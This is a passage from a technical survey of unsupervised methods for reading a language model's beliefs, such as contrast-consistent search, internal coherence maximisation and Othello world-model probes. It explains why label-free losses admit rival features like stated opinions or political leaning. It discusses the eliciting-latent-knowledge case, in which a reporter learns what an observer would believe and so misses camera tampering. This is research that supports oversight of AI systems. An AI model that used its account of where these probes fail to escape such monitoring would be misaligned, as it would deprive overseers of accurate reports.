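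Let h be any property of questions that takes the value 1 or 0, and define a probe by p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). The consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0. The confidence term is min{h, 1 − h}², which is also zero because either h or 1 − h is 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and its answer to each question is ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h.

For example, let h be 1 if the question starts with "Is" and 0 otherwise.

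| Question | Correct answer | h | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is 7 greater than 9? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This probe answers two of the three questions wrongly but has zero loss. Three questions allow eight patterns of answers, and all eight have zero loss. For 600 questions there are about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ patterns. A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so it can only approach zero loss, but this applies equally to a probe for truth and to any other probe.

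The loss can even be lower for an arbitrary property than for the model's own degree of confidence. Suppose a model represents a statement as 70% likely and its negation as 30% likely. These values are consistent, but the confidence term is 0.3² = 0.09, so a probe that outputs them scores worse than one that tracks the first word of the question. Changing the values to 90% and 10% lowers the loss to 0.01. Hänni also noted this gap. A low loss therefore doesn't establish that a probe's output is the model's probability, even if the probe and the model agree on every yes-or-no answer.

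Farquhar and colleagues also proved a more general theorem, which covers probes with any value of the loss. For any probe and any list of desired answers, there is a probe that gives those answers with the same loss. The new probe keeps the original probe's outputs on questions already answered as desired and replaces each output p with 1 − p on the others. For example, outputs of 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.2 and 0.7, which changes the answer from "Yes" to "No" but leaves the consistency term at 0.01. The proof needs a small correction to the confidence term, because the original term rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1.

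### Which of these probes could training find?

The theorems treat a probe's outputs as numbers that we can choose freely, but a real probe has to compute them from activations. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this may be impossible for the probes they construct, and that training may not find those probes even if it is possible. The result then depends on inductive bias, meaning whatever leads a learning method to one of many solutions that fit equally well. For CCS this includes the wording of the prompts, the optimisation algorithm and the model. Farquhar and colleagues know of no sound argument that any of these favours truth.

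Expressibility is a serious restriction because a direction that only reads h does not minimise the loss. Since h has the same value for both texts, the probe would output either 1 for both or 0 for both, and the consistency term would be 1. The probe needs a direction that shows whether the final "Yes" or "No" matches h. A language model may well compute whether an answer is correct, because this is useful for predicting text. Whether the answer matches the question's first word is much less useful. Whether it matches the opinion of someone mentioned in the text is also useful for prediction, so other people's opinions are more plausible rivals to truth than arbitrary properties are. In experiments, however, Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS could pick up even random words added to the prompts.

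The restriction to linear probes also weakens when there are few questions. With one wording each, 600 questions give 1,200 activation vectors, two per question. If a model has more coordinates than that, a linear probe can usually give these vectors almost any scores, within the balance that normalisation imposes. Burns and colleagues used about nine wordings per question, or some 10,800 vectors. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, a linear probe then can't produce most arbitrary patterns of scores, but it can still pick out properties that the model represents linearly.

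### Preferences, conserved quantities and game values

Other proposed losses leave similar gaps. Hänni's loss for finding a model's preferences uses the axioms of rational choice, which a ranking by expected rainfall satisfies as well as a ranking by utility. Let E(A) be the expected value of any quantity under gamble A. A lottery that leads to A with probability q and to C otherwise has the expected value qE(A) + (1 − q)E(C). Replacing A with B changes this by q(E(B) − E(A)), so mixing A and B with the same third gamble never reverses their order. This is the independence axiom, and it holds whatever the quantity is.

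John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the converse, that any ranking that satisfies all the axioms orders gambles by the expected value of some quantity. The axioms therefore describe all such rankings and can't select one of them. Hänni suggested prompting or fine-tuning the model to make its preferences more prominent. This might change which feature the search finds, but not which features the loss allows.

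The proposed search for conserved quantities in a physics simulator has the same weakness. If energy and momentum each stay constant within a run and vary between runs, then energy plus any multiple of momentum does too. The search might recover only the set of such combinations, without singling out energy or momentum.

Hänni wrote down relations that a network's estimate of a board game position's value should satisfy, where −1 is a certain loss and 1 is a certain win. If v satisfies them, so does v³. Hänni proposes to rule out such alternatives with a calibration test, in which positions with readings between −0.2 and −0.1 should have an average result of about −0.15. If v is accurate, v³ would fail this test. But the test compares readings with actual results, so an overconfident network's own estimate would also fail.

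### What labels can't separate

Labels specify the right answers only for the inputs that people can label. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case in which two very different functions fit every label. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor takes the beginning of a video from the vault's camera and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts the rest of the video. Another network, the reporter, does the job of a probe but can be far more complicated. It uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on videos in which they can tell what happened.

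Training might produce what Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the direct translator searches these variables for the diamond and reports where it is. Training might instead produce the human simulator, which uses only the predicted video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe. As long as people judge every training video correctly, the two give the same answers and have the same loss. But if a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the direct translator answers "No" and the human simulator answers "Yes".

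Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. If people misjudge 10 of 1,000 videos, the direct translator contradicts 10 labels and the human simulator contradicts none.

A linear probe is too simple to reproduce human reasoning, so it could act as a human simulator only if the model already computes what a person would believe. A model that predicts camera images might not compute this, but a language model probably does, because what people write depends on what they believe. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to have features for the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people.

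This is an instance of a general problem in the philosophy of science. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, distinguishes a concept's meaning from its extension, the set of things it applies to. Labelled examples give only part of the extension, and many concepts share that part. For example, a network may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where we see a plane. Räz also applies Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument that the best explanation on a limited list may be false because the true one is not on it. Methods that match a network's neurons against a fixed list of concepts will return the closest match even if the network uses a concept that is not on the list.

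For someone who only wants to read off values, confusing two concepts matters only if they differ on some possible input. The risk is that they coincide in the training data but differ on later inputs.

### Reading directions and writing directions

A small example shows what a probe learns in such a case. Suppose that a network's activations have two coordinates and contain two features with values s₁ and s₂. Feature 1 contributes s₁ · (1, 0) and feature 2 contributes s₂ · (0.6, 0.8), so the activations are

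a = (s₁ + 0.6s₂, 0.8s₂).

There is no noise, and the probe is a weighted sum with no added constant. We call (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) the features' writing directions. The reading direction for feature 1 is the vector whose dot product with a equals s₁, whatever s₂ is. Its dot product with (1, 0) must be 1 and its dot product with (0.6, 0.8) must be 0, so it is (1, −0.75). The cosine between this vector and (1, 0) is 1/1.25 = 0.8, so feature 1's reading and writing directions are about 37 degrees apart.

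The large weight on the second coordinate only cancels feature 2, since feature 1 contributes nothing to that coordinate. Haufe (2013) made a similar point about brain recordings. Forward models describe how brain activity produces the measured signals, and backward models recover the activity from the signals. The weights of a backward model can mislead researchers about where or when a signal arose.

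The directions also have different effects when added to the activations. Adding (1, 0) raises feature 1 by 1 and leaves feature 2 unchanged. Adding (1, −0.75) raises feature 1 by about 1.56 and lowers feature 2 by about 0.94.

As in the earlier example of truth and formality, the difference of class means gives the writing direction if the other feature averages zero in both groups, and least-squares regression gives the reading direction. Marks and Tegmark (2023) describe the same contrast for truth in *The Geometry of Truth*. Logistic regression, a standard way to train a classifier, tilts away from the direction of truth to reduce interference from other features, while the difference of means recovers it. To classify new data of the same kind, they turn the difference of means into a reading direction by multiplying it by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how the activations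 vary within each class.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, connect these directions by a single formula,

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference of means, Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes, I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number. In the two-coordinate example, a very small λ gives the direction of (1, −0.75) and a very large one gives the direction of (1, 0).

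They tested directions along this range for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They scaled each intervention so that all directions changed the models' predictions on neutral text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for reading was. For sentiment, however, an intermediate direction had a 27% to 56% stronger effect than the difference of means itself, although this advantage shrank or disappeared when they matched the texts used for reading and steering.

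The angle between the directions depends on the concept and the model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the directions found by logistic regression and the difference of means in a Llama and a Qwen model. For compassion, the two directions almost coincided, with an average cosine of 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty, the average cosine was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, which corresponds to the 37 degrees in the example.

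A probe agrees with a model's own variable if its outputs match the variable's values. The probe can do this without pointing in the direction along which the model writes the variable, so agreement alone does not show that the model stores the concept along the probe's direction.

Now suppose that the two features always have the same value in training, so s₁ = s₂ = s. The activations are then s · (1.6, 0.8), and any weights with 1.6w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 1 fit perfectly. These include (1, −0.75), which reads feature 1, and (0, 1.25), which reads feature 2. The shortest such vector is (0.5, 0.25), and gradient descent on the squared error converges to it if the weights start at zero. A probe with these weights outputs 0.5s₁ + 0.5s₂. If the features later differ, with s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1, it outputs 0.

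The difference of class means has the same problem. With s equal to 1 or −1, it is (3.2, 1.6), in the same direction as (0.5, 0.25). Regression and the difference of means give different directions when the features are equal in most examples but not all. If they are equal in 90% of the examples in each class, the difference of means is still about 23 degrees from feature 1's writing direction. Regression finds the exact reading direction from any sample that includes one case of each kind, although it would need many more examples if the data were noisy.

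### What could narrow the choice

One remedy is to add relations that the rivals violate. For example, we could also require "A and B" to be true exactly when A and B are both true. Most properties of a question's wording will fail this test. The exact opposite of truth will fail it too. If A is true and B is false, then "A and B" is false, and swapping all three values makes "A and B" true even though A is now false. Burns and colleagues mention conjunctions as a way to tell the "true" end of the scale from the "false" end.

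But many candidates satisfy the rules of logic. If k simple statements are logically independent, we can label each one true or false at random and work out every compound sentence from these labels. All 2ᵏ resulting assignments obey the rules of propositional logic. Farquhar and colleagues argue that extra relations might exclude trivial distractions such as random words, but not other people's beliefs, which can also be consistent. Christiano and colleagues likewise suspect that some false account will always pass, because otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to establish the truth. Hänni suggests adding a few labelled facts, such as 2 + 2 = 4, but a label rules out only the candidates that disagree with it, and most points of view agree that 2 + 2 = 4.

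Penalties for complexity can also favour a blend of features over either feature alone, as two penalties do in the two-coordinate example. A penalty on the sum of squared weights favours (0.5, 0.25). Hänni's suggestion, a penalty on the sum of absolute weights, favours (0.625, 0), whose reading is 0.625s₁ + 0.375s₂.

Christiano and colleagues doubt that penalising the reporter's complexity would reliably favour the direct translator. A human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, which adds complexity, but that model has a fixed size. The direct translator may become more complicated as the predictor's variables move further from human concepts, for example from objects to atoms. They are more hopeful about penalising computation time, since the direct translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made.

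The Alignment Research Center invited further proposals in early 2022 and received 197. One idea in its *ELK prize results* is to penalise sudden changes in the reporter's answers. Suppose a robber carries out a series of thefts, each time putting a fake picture in front of the camera a little faster. Once the move fits between two video frames, a viewer's belief changes abruptly, although the theft is almost the same as before, so the penalty would count against a reporter that gives the viewer's belief. The objection is that the predictor's activations may not change smoothly with the world either. If they encode a list of sentences, inserting "not" changes the list slightly but greatly changes the situation it describes. This objection uses a worst-case standard, under which a single conceivable failure defeats a proposal, so it is little evidence of how often a penalty would work in practice.

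More varied data can rule out rival solutions. In the two-coordinate example, one training case with s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1 adds the equation 0.4w₁ − 0.8w₂ = 1. Together with 1.6w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 1, this leaves (w₁, w₂) = (1, −0.75) as the only solution. In a large network, ruling out each rival requires data that separate it from the concept.

Marks and Tegmark collected such data to separate truth from likely wording. For statements that a city is in a certain country, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log-probability the largest Llama-2 model gave the text. For the same statements with "not" inserted, the correlation was −0.63. A probe that tracked only how likely the text was would do badly on a mixture of the two. Räz recommends using synthetic datasets with labels for the intermediate concepts a network might learn, and checking results with several methods that have different weaknesses.

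The human simulator is harder to exclude, because excluding it requires correct labels for cases that observers would get wrong. Christiano and colleagues consider asking a person to tamper with the camera and then label the result. Such labels would count against a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not against one that simulates an observer who checks for every trick a person could devise. The second reporter would be wrong only about tampering that no person understands, and nobody could label those cases correctly.

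## Experiments with label-free losses

Many properties can satisfy a label-free loss, but training may still find truth if truth is the property the network represents most prominently. Training without labels tests this most directly, because only the concept's naturalness and the loss can guide the search. Researchers use labels only afterward, to score the answers.

### The first results with CCS

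Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models released between 2019 and 2021: RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-J, T5, UnifiedQA and T0. They took ten datasets, including product reviews, news topics, story endings and common-sense problems, and turned each item into a question with two possible answers. They ran CCS ten times from different starting weights and kept the run with the lowest loss, a choice that needs no labels.

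Burns and colleagues compared CCS with the models' own answers. In zero-shot prompting, a model gets a question without worked examples, and the option with the higher probability counts as its answer. Some models give one option the higher probability whatever the question, so they calibrated the answers by shifting the threshold until each option was chosen half the time. They left T0 out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets. For the other five models, calibrated zero-shot prompting was right 67.2% of the time and CCS 71.2%. Logistic regression trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%.

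CCS was therefore somewhat more accurate than the models' outputs, but it missed much of the information that a linear probe could extract from the same activations. On GPT-J it reached 61.7%, against 78.1% for the supervised probe, and on RoBERTa it did slightly worse than calibrated zero-shot prompting. Its accuracy varied about half as much with the wording of the question.

The probes also worked on tasks they had not been trained on. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained separately on each one. This is hard to explain if CCS learned a quirk of each dataset, such as one answer being correct more often.

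Burns and colleagues also tried to make the models answer wrongly. They began each prompt with a prefix of several wrongly answered questions, expecting the models to imitate the errors. The prefix had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while its CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probing bet predicts this result if the prefix made UnifiedQA give answers that it represented as false.

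But correctly answered questions in the prefix had a similar effect on the model's behaviour, so the prefix may have lowered accuracy because it was unfamiliar, and not because the model copied the errors. The result also depended on which activations the probe used. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the question, and a decoder, which produces the answer. CCS stayed accurate on the encoder's activations, but its accuracy on the decoder's activations fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as much as the accuracy of the model's outputs. Models trained to answer wrongly on cue allow a cleaner test.

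Burns and colleagues concluded that truth is a salient feature. CCS often did well with few unlabelled pairs, and sometimes with only one. A simpler method did nearly as well, reaching 70.1% accuracy, although it does not require opposite answers to get opposite probabilities. It subtracts the activations for the "No" text from those for the "Yes" text, then uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences vary most. The answer depends on which side of zero a difference falls along that direction.

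### Bananas, sheds and Alice

These results left open whether CCS found truth because of its logical structure or because truth happened to be the most prominent difference within the pairs. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding a more prominent feature. They used DeepMind's Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5 (11 billion parameters), and a version of T5 trained further to follow instructions. They trained each CCS probe from 50 starting points and reported all the results, instead of keeping only the run with the lowest loss.

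In the first test, the models read pairs of texts containing the same film review, one labelled "positive" and the other "negative". Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" to both texts in a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to both texts in the other half. For Chinchilla, the label-free methods classified the reviews well without these words, but their accuracy fell to chance (50%) with them. PCA and k-means, which sorts the differences into two clusters, both identified the added word with high accuracy. The CCS probes split into two groups, and a substantial number identified the word with 100% accuracy. Supervised probes could still classify the reviews by sentiment, so that information was still present.

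Because the added word is the same in both texts of a pair, CCS can find it only through a direction that combines it with the final label. According to a comment in the forum post *Discussion challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge*, the learned probe uses such a direction, and its output is high for "Banana" with "positive" and for "Shed" with "negative", and low for the other two combinations. Half of the "positive" texts then have a high output and half a low one, so subtracting the group's average does not remove the feature. Chinchilla apparently has a direction for this combination, though its use to the model is unclear.

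The second test was more realistic. The prompt described a character called Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review. Farquhar and colleagues chose her opinions at random, so a probe that reproduced them perfectly would be right about the reviews only half the time. The label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment of the review. One mention of her opinion was enough to produce this effect on Chinchilla and the original T5, but on the instruction-tuned T5 it became clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

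The test shows that CCS can miss the intended concept, but it doesn't establish that the probes found a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a feature that tracks whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appears in both places would give identical results.

A third test came closer to that question by not stating Alice's opinion. The models chose between two topics for a text after seeing examples of Alice's answers. She was right except when the topic was a company, an answer she avoided because, according to the examples, she was an anti-capitalist. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for companies, while doing well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answer, as did CCS on the instruction-tuned T5. This kind of error is the most worrying for anyone who wants a model's own view, but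 it is also the least robust of the three results.

Two less prominent results help to explain when label-free methods find the correct answer. When Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" and "Shed" to the topic task on Chinchilla, the correct answer still varied along the first principal component and the added word along the second. PCA and k-means found the correct answer. On the original T5, all the label-free methods were near chance on the same task. Logistic regression could solve it, so the concept was decodable but apparently not salient enough for the label-free methods to find.

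### Why CCS behaves like PCA

Farquhar and colleagues also compared CCS and PCA question by question. In every case tested, the two methods agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. This suggests that CCS's consistency requirement adds little. The pairs already determine much of what both methods find, because they hold most of the text fixed and change only the answer.

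Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain the similarity with a short calculation. Let X and Y be the readings of the "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction. After normalisation both average zero, so the variance of their difference is

Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY),

where E means the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the readings are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. A direction with high variance in the differences therefore tends to satisfy both parts of the CCS loss.

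The match is not exact, because a probe can compensate for low variance with larger weights. If a weak feature's readings always have opposite signs, scaling up its weights can push the probabilities arbitrarily close to 0 and 1, so weak and strong features can reach equally low losses. But training starts with small weights, and a strong feature lowers the loss sooner. The preference for salient features therefore probably comes from how the probe is trained, not from the loss itself.

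### Cluster normalisation

If a known kind of feature distracts the probe, one remedy is to remove it before training. Laurito and colleagues proposed a way to do this without knowing what the distracting feature is. They first average the activations of the two texts in each pair. The average keeps what the texts share, such as the word "Banana", and should cancel what distinguishes them, including which one is true. A clustering algorithm then groups pairs with similar averages. They normalise the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately within each cluster, instead of over the whole dataset.

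To see why this can work, suppose the distracting feature is +1 for "Banana" with "positive" or "Shed" with "negative", and −1 otherwise. Its average among the "positive" texts in the whole dataset is zero, so ordinary normalisation doesn't change it. But in the "Banana" cluster, every "positive" text has the value +1 and every "negative" text has −1, so subtracting each group's average within the cluster makes all the values zero. The difference between true and false texts remains if half of the reviews in the cluster are positive, because half of the "positive" texts are then true and half are false.

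The table gives the average accuracy on the sentiment of the reviews for Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Distractor | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

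The gains are large in three of the four cases, and they support the diagnosis, since the same loss recovered sentiment once a salient competing feature was removed. But the distractions were generally weaker than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. On Mistral, only a few of the ordinary CCS probes followed Alice's stated opinion, although most were near chance on the reviews. Laurito and colleagues also could not reproduce the effect of Alice's unstated opinion on the three models they tested.

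If nearly all the reviews in a cluster are positive, nearly all of its "positive" texts are true, so cluster normalisation removes truth along with the distractor when it subtracts their average. The method works best when each cluster contains a balanced mixture of answers, which nobody can confirm without labels.

Cluster normalisation also didn't change the effect of the prompt. Laurito and colleagues asked Mistral to judge a set of claims, many of them based on common misconceptions. With or without cluster normalisation, PCA reached 66% with a plain prompt and 79% when the prompt told the model to interpret claims literally and avoid myths. Supervised probes reached 81% with either prompt, so the correct answers were about equally decodable, and the wording seems to have changed how prominent they were. Laurito and colleagues describe this as a change in the quality of the knowledge,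 and stress that their method can't separate a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

### Internal coherence maximisation

A different approach is to search for a set of labels instead of a direction in the activations. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call their version internal coherence maximisation (ICM). It looks for labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another. For a dataset D of inputs xᵢ with proposed labels yᵢ, the score is

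U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I(D).

P is the probability the model gives to a label after seeing the other examples, I(D) counts logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between these two terms. Labelling "honesty is more harmless than lying" as true makes the model more likely to label "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests" as true, and vice versa, because both fit a concept of harmlessness that the model has already learned. Without the contradiction term, labelling everything "true" could score well, since the model would easily pick up the pattern.

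Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM starts with about eight random labels and adds to them step by step. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, which helps it escape a poor start. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned the same pretrained model on the examples with ICM's labels.

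The tasks were to judge solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K), answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and which of two replies was more helpful and harmless (Alpaca). The experiments used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters for the maths task and 70 billion for the others. For Alpaca, the comparison model trained on one person's judgement of each example, while the test answers combined the judgements of four people.

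| Task | CCS | Fine-tuned on ICM labels | Fine-tuned on labels from people or the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

These results are much better than those of CCS. ICM also worked on a task that people find difficult, which is to tell which of two blog posts was written by a man and which by a woman. Human annotators were right 60% of the time, while ICM was right about 80% of the time, as often as a model trained on correct labels.

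ICM tests whether a natural concept can be found without labels, but it bears on the probing bet only indirectly because it uses the model's output probabilities rather than looking for a feature in the activations. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account in which the most coherent labels are those with the shortest description according to the pretrained model. This is close to Hänni's idea that a natural concept needs few specifications given what the model has already learned.

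One control also gives some evidence that the labels reflect the model's own version of a concept. Wen and colleagues made other sets of labels by adding random errors to the correct ones until each set was exactly as accurate as ICM's. With labelled examples in the prompt, Llama did substantially better with ICM's labels, a difference that accuracy alone can't explain. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's mistakes, unlike random ones, fit the model's understanding of the task.

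They also built a task on which ICM should fail. They counted whichever poem in a pair mentioned the sun as the "better" one, but they prompted Llama only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. Llama can surely tell whether a poem contains the word "sun", but nothing in the prompt or the score connected that concept with quality.

Some of ICM's success may have simpler causes. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested parts of the method separately in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (early 2026). One alternative, bootstrapping, puts the model's own predictions into the next prompt as examples and repeats the process. Simple methods like this came close to ICM on several tasks. On Alpaca, one example with a random label brought the model within a percentage point of its accuracy with correctly labelled examples. This suggests that examples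 often help by showing the model what kind of answer to give, and that these datasets are a weak test of these methods.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found a leak in the TruthfulQA test. The consistency rule grouped responses that had the same correct label, so one obviously false response could reveal that several others were false. When they ran the published ICM code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and a user without labels wouldn't know when to stop.

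The method has nonetheless worked beyond benchmarks. Wen and colleagues used a scaled-up variant to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a scoring model on those pairs, and used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with human labels, with better results on chat and safety and worse results on maths and code. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, an earlier assistant built from Claude 3.5 Haiku outperformed its human-supervised counterpart.

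### Rivals in real data

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) applied CCS, PCA, bootstrapping and several other methods to harder datasets. They also included probes trained with labels on an easy task (judging which of two numbers is larger), hoping these would work on other questions too.

Their first dataset, used with Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), contained pairs of solutions to maths problems, one correct and one incorrect. They added a cue to one solution at random. When the cue was a statement that a professor agreed with that solution's answer, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the cue was extra punctuation, and most stayed within 2 points when it was a change of tense.

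Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion does the most damage because it is the most salient cue. This fits the earlier experiments, but Canavan's group inferred how salient each cue is relative to the others from the drops themselves. The explanation would be stronger with a separate measurement of how prominent each cue is in the activations, like the principal components in the "Banana" tests.

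In two other datasets, the rival features occurred naturally. LIAR consists of political statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the question was whether a statement was left-wing, every method mostly followed political leaning, as it should. When the question was whether the statement was factually correct, all the methods except some ensembles still followed political leaning more closely than accuracy. Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, gave a similar result. When the question was whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping followed toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely. Even probes trained on labelled number comparisons made these mistakes, so a few easy labels from another task did not solve the problem.

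Unbalanced data can cause problems even without a rival feature. If every maths solution in the training set is correct, every text that calls its solution true is true, and every text that calls it false is false. Normalisation should then remove information about truth along with information about the final word. CCS and PCA did perform worse in this case. The same argument applies when every solution is incorrect. Surprisingly, both methods then performed as well as with balanced data, or better.

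In another test, this time on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with normative political claims, which have no agreed answer. They wanted confident scores for the maths and middling scores for the politics, and measured what share of the variance in the combined scores came from the maths. The share would approach 100% if the political scores were all close to the average maths score, and would be 50% if the two sets had the same distribution. No label-free or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, although some were good at telling correct maths from incorrect.

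The methods failed in different ways. CCS separated the maths from the politics instead of true from false. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the team's summary of the work, reports that bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. The bootstrapping result is a failure if we want neutral scores, but the scores don't necessarily disagree with the model's own concept of truth. The model might represent those claims as true, and a faithful probe would then also score them confidently.

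Canavan and colleagues tried combining the CCS loss on the difficult data with a supervised loss on the easy data. They also tried ensembles, which took a weighted vote among 128 or 256 directions in case some of them tracked the right concept. Both methods helped sometimes, but not reliably. Ensembles of principal components avoided tracking political leaning on LIAR but still confused explicitness with toxicity on Civil Comments. Cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve results when a professor's opinion was the distractor.

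### When there are no labels to check against

In these experiments, label-free methods tend to find the most salient feature that fits the loss, which is sometimes the intended concept. Whether a concept is natural enough for a probe to recover therefore depends on the dataset, the prompt and the layer as well as the model, because the concept has to stand out more than the other features that fit the loss.

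One defense of these methods is that ordinary datasets may have no such rivals. Farquhar and colleagues agree that a dataset is unlikely to contain anything as drastic as the "Banana" cue, and CCS found something close to truth in many of the original ten datasets. This defense is reasonable for tasks like those, but weaker for politics or online comments, where the rivals were already in the data.

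The larger problem is that we know which datasets are safe only because we have labels for them. If a probe tracks political leaning on LIAR, we can tell from its low accuracy. Without labels, we have only the loss, which can be as low for political leaning as for the intended feature. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed until they cause serious harm.

Looking through the examples that a probe separates would expose a crude distractor like "Banana", but not a feature for what people generally believe. Like the human simulator, such a feature is wrong only where people are wrong, and those are the cases where a label-free method would be most useful.

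Even the experiments described as label-free used labels for some choices, including which end of the scale means "true". *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false output that still includes CCS, also uses labels to make that choice. Canavan and colleagues chose the layer where CCS worked best on the unmodified maths problems, and Wen and colleagues reported CCS's best accuracy over all layers. Someone without labels would have to make these choices another way, or borrow them from a similar task and assume that the same feature is still the most salient. Mistral's 13-point gain from a change of prompt is a reason to doubt that assumption.

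## Models of games and simulated worlds

Label-free methods are hard to judge on ordinary text because nobody can list everything a language model might represent instead of truth. In a board game or a simulated physical system, researchers know the exact state at every moment, so they can compute many alternative concepts for the same inputs, train a probe for each, and see which one fits the network best.

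### Reading an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times during a game.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next move in Othello games. The network received only the names of squares, such as "C5", and no information about the board or the rules. After training on 20 million random legal games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation doesn't explain this, because another version trained without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had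 an error rate of only 0.02%.

They then trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, with an error rate of 20.4% even at the best layer, compared with about 27% on the same network before training. Nonlinear probes, small networks with one hidden layer, were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. If the edited board had N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted as errors any illegal moves among them and any legal moves missing from them. Errors averaged 2.68 without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edits worked even for boards that can't arise in legal play. Li and colleagues concluded that the network had a nonlinear representation of the board and used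 it to predict moves.

### Black and white, or mine and yours?

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler description of the same network. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A disc's label can therefore change while its colour stays the same. For example, the square D5 starts with a white disc, which Black turns black by opening with C5. The disc is now "yours", because White is about to move. White replies with C4, which leaves D5 black, but the disc becomes "mine" because it is Black's turn again.

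| Position | Disc on D5 | Player to move | Relative label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | White | Black | Yours |
| After Black plays C5 | Black | White | Yours |
| After White plays C4 | Black | Black | Mine |

The first move changes the colour but not the relative label, and the second changes the relative label but not the colour.

A linear probe can fail to recover disc colour from a network that represents discs as "mine" or "yours". Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let p be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. If b is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then b = m · p. Suppose the network stores m along one direction and p along another. Black discs then lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each colour occupies opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates them. A nonlinear probe can still recover the colour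 by computing the product.

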